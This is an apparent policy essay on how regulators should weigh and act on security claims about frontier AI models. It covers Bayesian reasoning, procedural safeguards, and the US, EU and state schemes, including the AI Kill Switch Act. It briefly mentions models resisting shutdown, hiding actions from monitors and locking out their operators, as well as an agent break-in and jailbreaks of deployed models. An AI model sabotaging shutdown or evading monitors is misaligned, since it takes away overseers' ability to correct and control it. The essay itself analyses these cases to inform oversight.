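Marginal risk and precaution both affect the decision by changing *L*. If attackers could do half the damage with a rival model anyway, the loss averted falls from 9 to 4.5, the threshold for withdrawal rises to 82%, and the same positive test no longer justifies withdrawal. If the loss is 900, as a precautionary argument might assume, the threshold is about 2%, and the bare claim is more than enough. Different assumptions about *L* explain much of the disagreement about biological weapons, where one side imagines a pandemic and the other a failed amateur. Anyone free to choose the size of the disaster can justify any measure, so a regulator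 should press for the reasoning behind *L* as hard as for the test results.

A negative test should also count. If the laboratory finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 23% to about 6%, and the pause should end. But if the testers had a small budget and would have detected only 30% of dangerous models, the chance falls only to about 19%, and the pause in the first row remains justified. A company that wants a restriction lifted therefore has a good reason to help the testers be thorough.

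The result depends heavily on the starting figure of 10%, and nobody knows the right figure. A regulator who starts at 2% reaches 5% after the claim and 30% after the positive test, while one who starts at 30% reaches 53% and 90%. They would disagree about a withdrawal even though neither has made an error. Only new evidence would bring their estimates closer together.

Suppose a newspaper repeats the original claim, and its only source is the person who made it. The newspaper would have printed the same story whether the claim was true or false, so the chance that the claim is true stays at 23%. A regulator who mistook the article for an independent report would raise that chance to 44%, and a second such article would raise it to 68%, almost enough for permanent withdrawal, although nobody had tested anything. The suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos came from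 one anonymous source, and it does not become more likely when other outlets repeat it. Many reports are partly independent and should move a regulator less than a fully independent report would. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, applied METR's own judgment to OpenAI's transcripts.

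## What procedure a security claim should go through

A regulator's estimate of a danger depends on the accuracy of the figures behind it. Procedure gives people with better information a chance to correct those figures, preferably before a restriction takes effect. Seven steps would make most such corrections possible for a security claim. All of them have precedents in existing law, but most schemes written for AI leave some out.

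### The seven steps

The agency should first write down which danger it believes in, what evidence it has for each link from capability to prevention, and what test result would change its mind. Having to name that result helps officials find out whether one exists, and the written reasons show the company and any later court what they have to examine. A detailed account of a jailbreak could teach others to use it, but the agency can describe what the model did without including the prompts. The EU already requires something similar of its own officials. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, a request for access to a model must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

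The company should then get notice and a chance to reply, because it usually knows the model best and can correct mistakes such as the Pentagon's about backdoors. But it might use the time to stall or to release what the agency fears. EU law on product safety checks, which the AI Act extends to general-purpose models, accounts for this risk. It normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before a measure takes effect. In urgent cases the authority can act at once, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The statute behind the Pentagon's second designation similarly gives the company 30 days to reply, except in urgent cases.

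Whoever brings a claim to the government should also disclose what they stand to gain or lose. For example, until somebody had checked Amazon's warning, officials needed to know about Amazon's business ties to Anthropic to judge it. Such a rule could frighten off employees who fear for their jobs, so the agency should be able to record a source's interests and keep the name confidential. The EU's AI Office promises confidentiality to people who use its whistleblower tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The US Supreme Court has a simple disclosure rule that requires outsiders who file a brief to say whether a party's lawyer wrote any of it and who paid for it.

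Somebody other than the claimant should then repeat the test, on rival models too. In the EU, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate risks at EU level, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do it. Few laboratories have the skill to repeat these tests, and every extra tester might leak the jailbreak. A developer may also repair its model before anyone else has tested the faulty version. In October three US agencies advised developers to preserve weights and test environments as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The advice is voluntary and covers incidents during training and evaluation. A government that restricts a model could make such preservation compulsory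 for the disputed version.

Before choosing a measure, the agency should name at least one milder alternative and explain why it would not be enough. Section 3252 already requires this of the Pentagon, but officials there repeated the statute's phrase without naming an alternative. Such a duty is easy to evade in that way, but harder if the company can propose alternatives and the agency has to answer them.

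Any interim measure should have an expiry date. Without one, an official has to decide to lift the restriction and may take the blame if something then goes wrong, so the restriction tends to stay. When an American federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, it lapses after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. To keep an attacker from waiting for a restriction on a model to lapse, the agency can renew it if the evidence still supports it. Under a 14-day limit, the export order of 12 June would have lapsed on 26 June unless Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified keeping Fable 5 switched off.

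Finally, the company should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the decision. Appeals have drawbacks, because judges lack technical knowledge and a company with good lawyers can use an appeal to delay a necessary measure. A court can limit the delay by keeping the restriction in force during the appeal and hearing the case quickly. Under the AI Act, the Court of Justice of the EU may also cancel, reduce or increase fines.

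### When the evidence is secret

An agency that cannot publish its evidence can still let somebody test it, for example by giving the developer an unclassified summary. In American criminal trials, a judge may let prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary if the defendant can still defend himself substantially as well as he could with the document. The agency's summary has to be specific enough for the developer to check. A developer can do little if it is told only that "a foreign group has obtained access", but it can search its logs if the agency adds that the access came through a partner's account in May.

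Closed review, in which a judge sees the evidence without the company present, protects secrets better. But even Britain's special advocates, the security-cleared lawyers who represent the excluded party, would struggle to spot a technical mistake without a cleared expert to help them. The US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance can call on outside advisers eligible for access to secrets, including specialists in communications technology. A similar list for AI would need people who have tested frontier models but have no stake in the company concerned or its rivals, and few people qualify.

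### What can wait in an emergency

If a model seems to be giving attackers serious new help, the agency may have to act before completing all seven steps. The timetable below is a proposal for claims about hacking.

| Step | Latest time | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|
| Short written reasons, the source's interests, the milder measures considered and an expiry date | With the order | These need only a page or two |
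| The company's reply | 2 days | A party under a US restraining order can ask to end it on two days' notice |
| Repeat of the test, including on rival models | 7 days | UK AISI got a long way towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a little over two days |
| Decision to lift, narrow or renew | 14 days | The limit on US restraining orders |
| Hearing before a judge, if the company wants one | Before any renewal takes effect | The company should not face a second period without one |

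Biological claims can't be tested decisively in a fortnight, because laboratory trials take months. The interim measure should therefore be one that users can tolerate for that long, such as stricter filters on a few topics.

Critics of procedure can reply that even two days is too long when a model is already in public use, since attackers keep whatever they obtain in the meantime. For this reason, the timetable lets officials issue an order first. But an order issued within hours is likely to be poorly targeted, as Lutnick's was. If testers examine the model before release, officials can do most of the work before outside users depend on it.

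### The US executive order on testing before release

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, sets up such a review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The government may have considerably longer before the public gets the model, because the partners get it first. The designation concerns only cyber capability, so a model with dangerous biological capabilities could fail to qualify.

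Participation in the review is voluntary, and the order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. But it leaves other legal powers intact, and ten days after the order Lutnick used export law to require a licence for Fable 5. A developer that declines the review may still need a licence. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes how much official machinery it creates.

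The government finished the detailed framework in August and did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders will not learn the criteria, the partners or the reasoning behind any result. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from left and right wants the framework published, and that developers of open models mostly did not see it in advance. The government has good reasons to hide the test questions, as CAISI does with its private benchmarks, but those reasons don't apply to the deadlines, the rules on who decides, or the complaints process.

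Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Excluding open models reassures people who fear restrictions on open research, but testing before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones because nobody can recall their weights after release.

The executive order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company cannot use it to demand reasons for a designation or to appeal one. In effect, the order provides a test and some time, and leaves the other steps to officials' discretion.

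Earlier testing alone would not have prevented the Fable 5 dispute, because the US government acted on a different bypass from the one UK AISI had already found. Testing before release helps much more if the government says beforehand what results would justify a delay, and if it keeps testing after release, because a few specialists will never try everything that millions of users do.

### How the other schemes compare

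The table compares the executive order with three laws and a bill. Its last column shows what a company can rely on if officials believe its model is dangerous.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who examines the danger | What the company can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | In force; participation is voluntary | The NSA, with a classified test | Confidentiality, but no enforceable rights |
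| EU AI Act, Articles 90 to 93 | Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 | The AI Office or independent experts | Reasons, a hearing and review by the EU's courts |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer, which publishes its assessment | The law gives no power to withdraw a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer, with a state office to oversee it | The law gives no power to withdraw a model |
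| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee on 26 November | The Department of Homeland Security | A proportionate order |

The European scheme has the most complete sequence. Under Article 90, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can request information (Article 91), evaluate the model (Article 92), and ask the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make the provider's commitments binding instead of taking further action. This gives both sides a chance to find a narrower measure.

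The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* describes the AI Act scientific panel's 60 members as independent experts who serve for two years. The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The Commission's publicly reported steps so far are requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to 24 August, five days earlier than Mondaq does. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission is reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies. Mondaq reports instead that the 30 or so requests concern copyright and summaries of training data, and that a separate set concerns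 safety. On either account, a request does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

On 11 September, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of a model recall when a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it answer. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out the details, including written replies and access to the file, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The draft also covered interim measures in urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*.

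In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says that talk of dangerous AI may be marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. As a general rule, this shortcut would keep a candid developer's model off the market while letting a quieter rival sell an equally dangerous one, even if it seems fair to a company that exaggerates.

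The American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety policies and, for each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and how much outsiders took part in it. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about that risk. The ban could in principle apply to a developer that invents a danger as well as one that hides it, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu, lists Illinois, California and New York among the states that have passed AI oversight laws. Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify models. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits,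 which would also have given them a reason to look for a lenient certifier.

Reporting deadlines also differ. New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would allow seven days. A report that takes 15 days arrives too late to help a regulator decide whether to renew a 14-day restriction.

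Congress could also override the states. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar them from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed on 19 November to keep state laws that protect people more. No text of that proposal had appeared a week later.

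### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would require developers to keep the technical means to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Lieu argues that the government lacked clear power to order this. MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* quotes him as saying the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" invoked export law against Mythos and Fable.

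The bill provides for narrower measures better than the export order does. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, an order would have to be proportionate, so officials could disable a single capability or limit access before shutting down a model. Possible triggers include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Defying an emergency order carries penalties of up to $20 million a day.

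Yet the bill might not cover either of the cases its supporters cite. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test of an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to others. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and the bill covers only systems that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so officials would have to count earlier Claude models as the same system for it to qualify. Amazon's complaint also concerned misuse by people, while most of the bill's listed triggers concern a model acting against its developer's wishes.

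*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) calls the idea science fiction. The article opens with an AI that has locked its operators out of its own servers. An order to the developer would achieve little in that situation, though a developer that had rehearsed a shutdown would still be better placed than one that had not. A shutdown mechanism would also let an intruder who seized it cut off every hospital or company that relies on the model. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January.

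### Reviewers who depend on the developer

All these schemes need people who can test a model, and many of those people work for the developers. After the export order, Anthropic offered US government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and a "significant compute allocation". *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google were also submitting models for review in June, while the White House pressed Meta to join.

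The developer's help improves a test but makes the testers more dependent on the developer. A developer that grants access as a favour can withhold its next model after a damaging report, and METR admitted that a similar worry influenced its drafting. A developer that also supplies the computing power limits how thorough the test can be. Its engineers know how to get the best performance from the model, but they can also steer testers away from its weaknesses.

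A legal right of access removes the first danger, and the EU has one, with fines for refusal. Legislators could charge all large developers a fee to pay for the testers' computing power, and let the testers spend it as they choose. Developers' staff could answer questions without sitting in on every test. The European Commission is also looking for ways to place evaluators inside companies, and its *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on these "embedded" evaluations. Evaluators who work inside a company for months see more than METR could in six days, but they may also come to share the company's assumptions.

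The same problem is worse with auditors whom the company hires. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that under the voluntary accord six companies signed with the White House in September, each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, pollution auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported pollution as just below the legal limit when it was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. An AI regulator could copy all three changes, although random assignment would have less effect with so few qualified auditors.

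The field is small, so even official experts have ties to it. The EU's scientific panel includes Adam Gleave, according to Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*. He leads FAR.AI, which tests developers' safeguards. Members serve in a personal capacity. A rule against all such ties would exclude much of the relevant knowledge, so it would be more practical to publish the ties and keep each member out of cases that affect their own organisation.

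A reviewer who depends on a developer is only partly independent and has a reason to be lenient, so an alarming finding from such a reviewer deserves more weight than a reassuring one. Before relying on a reassuring finding, a regulator should ask whether the reviewer was free to publish the opposite result.
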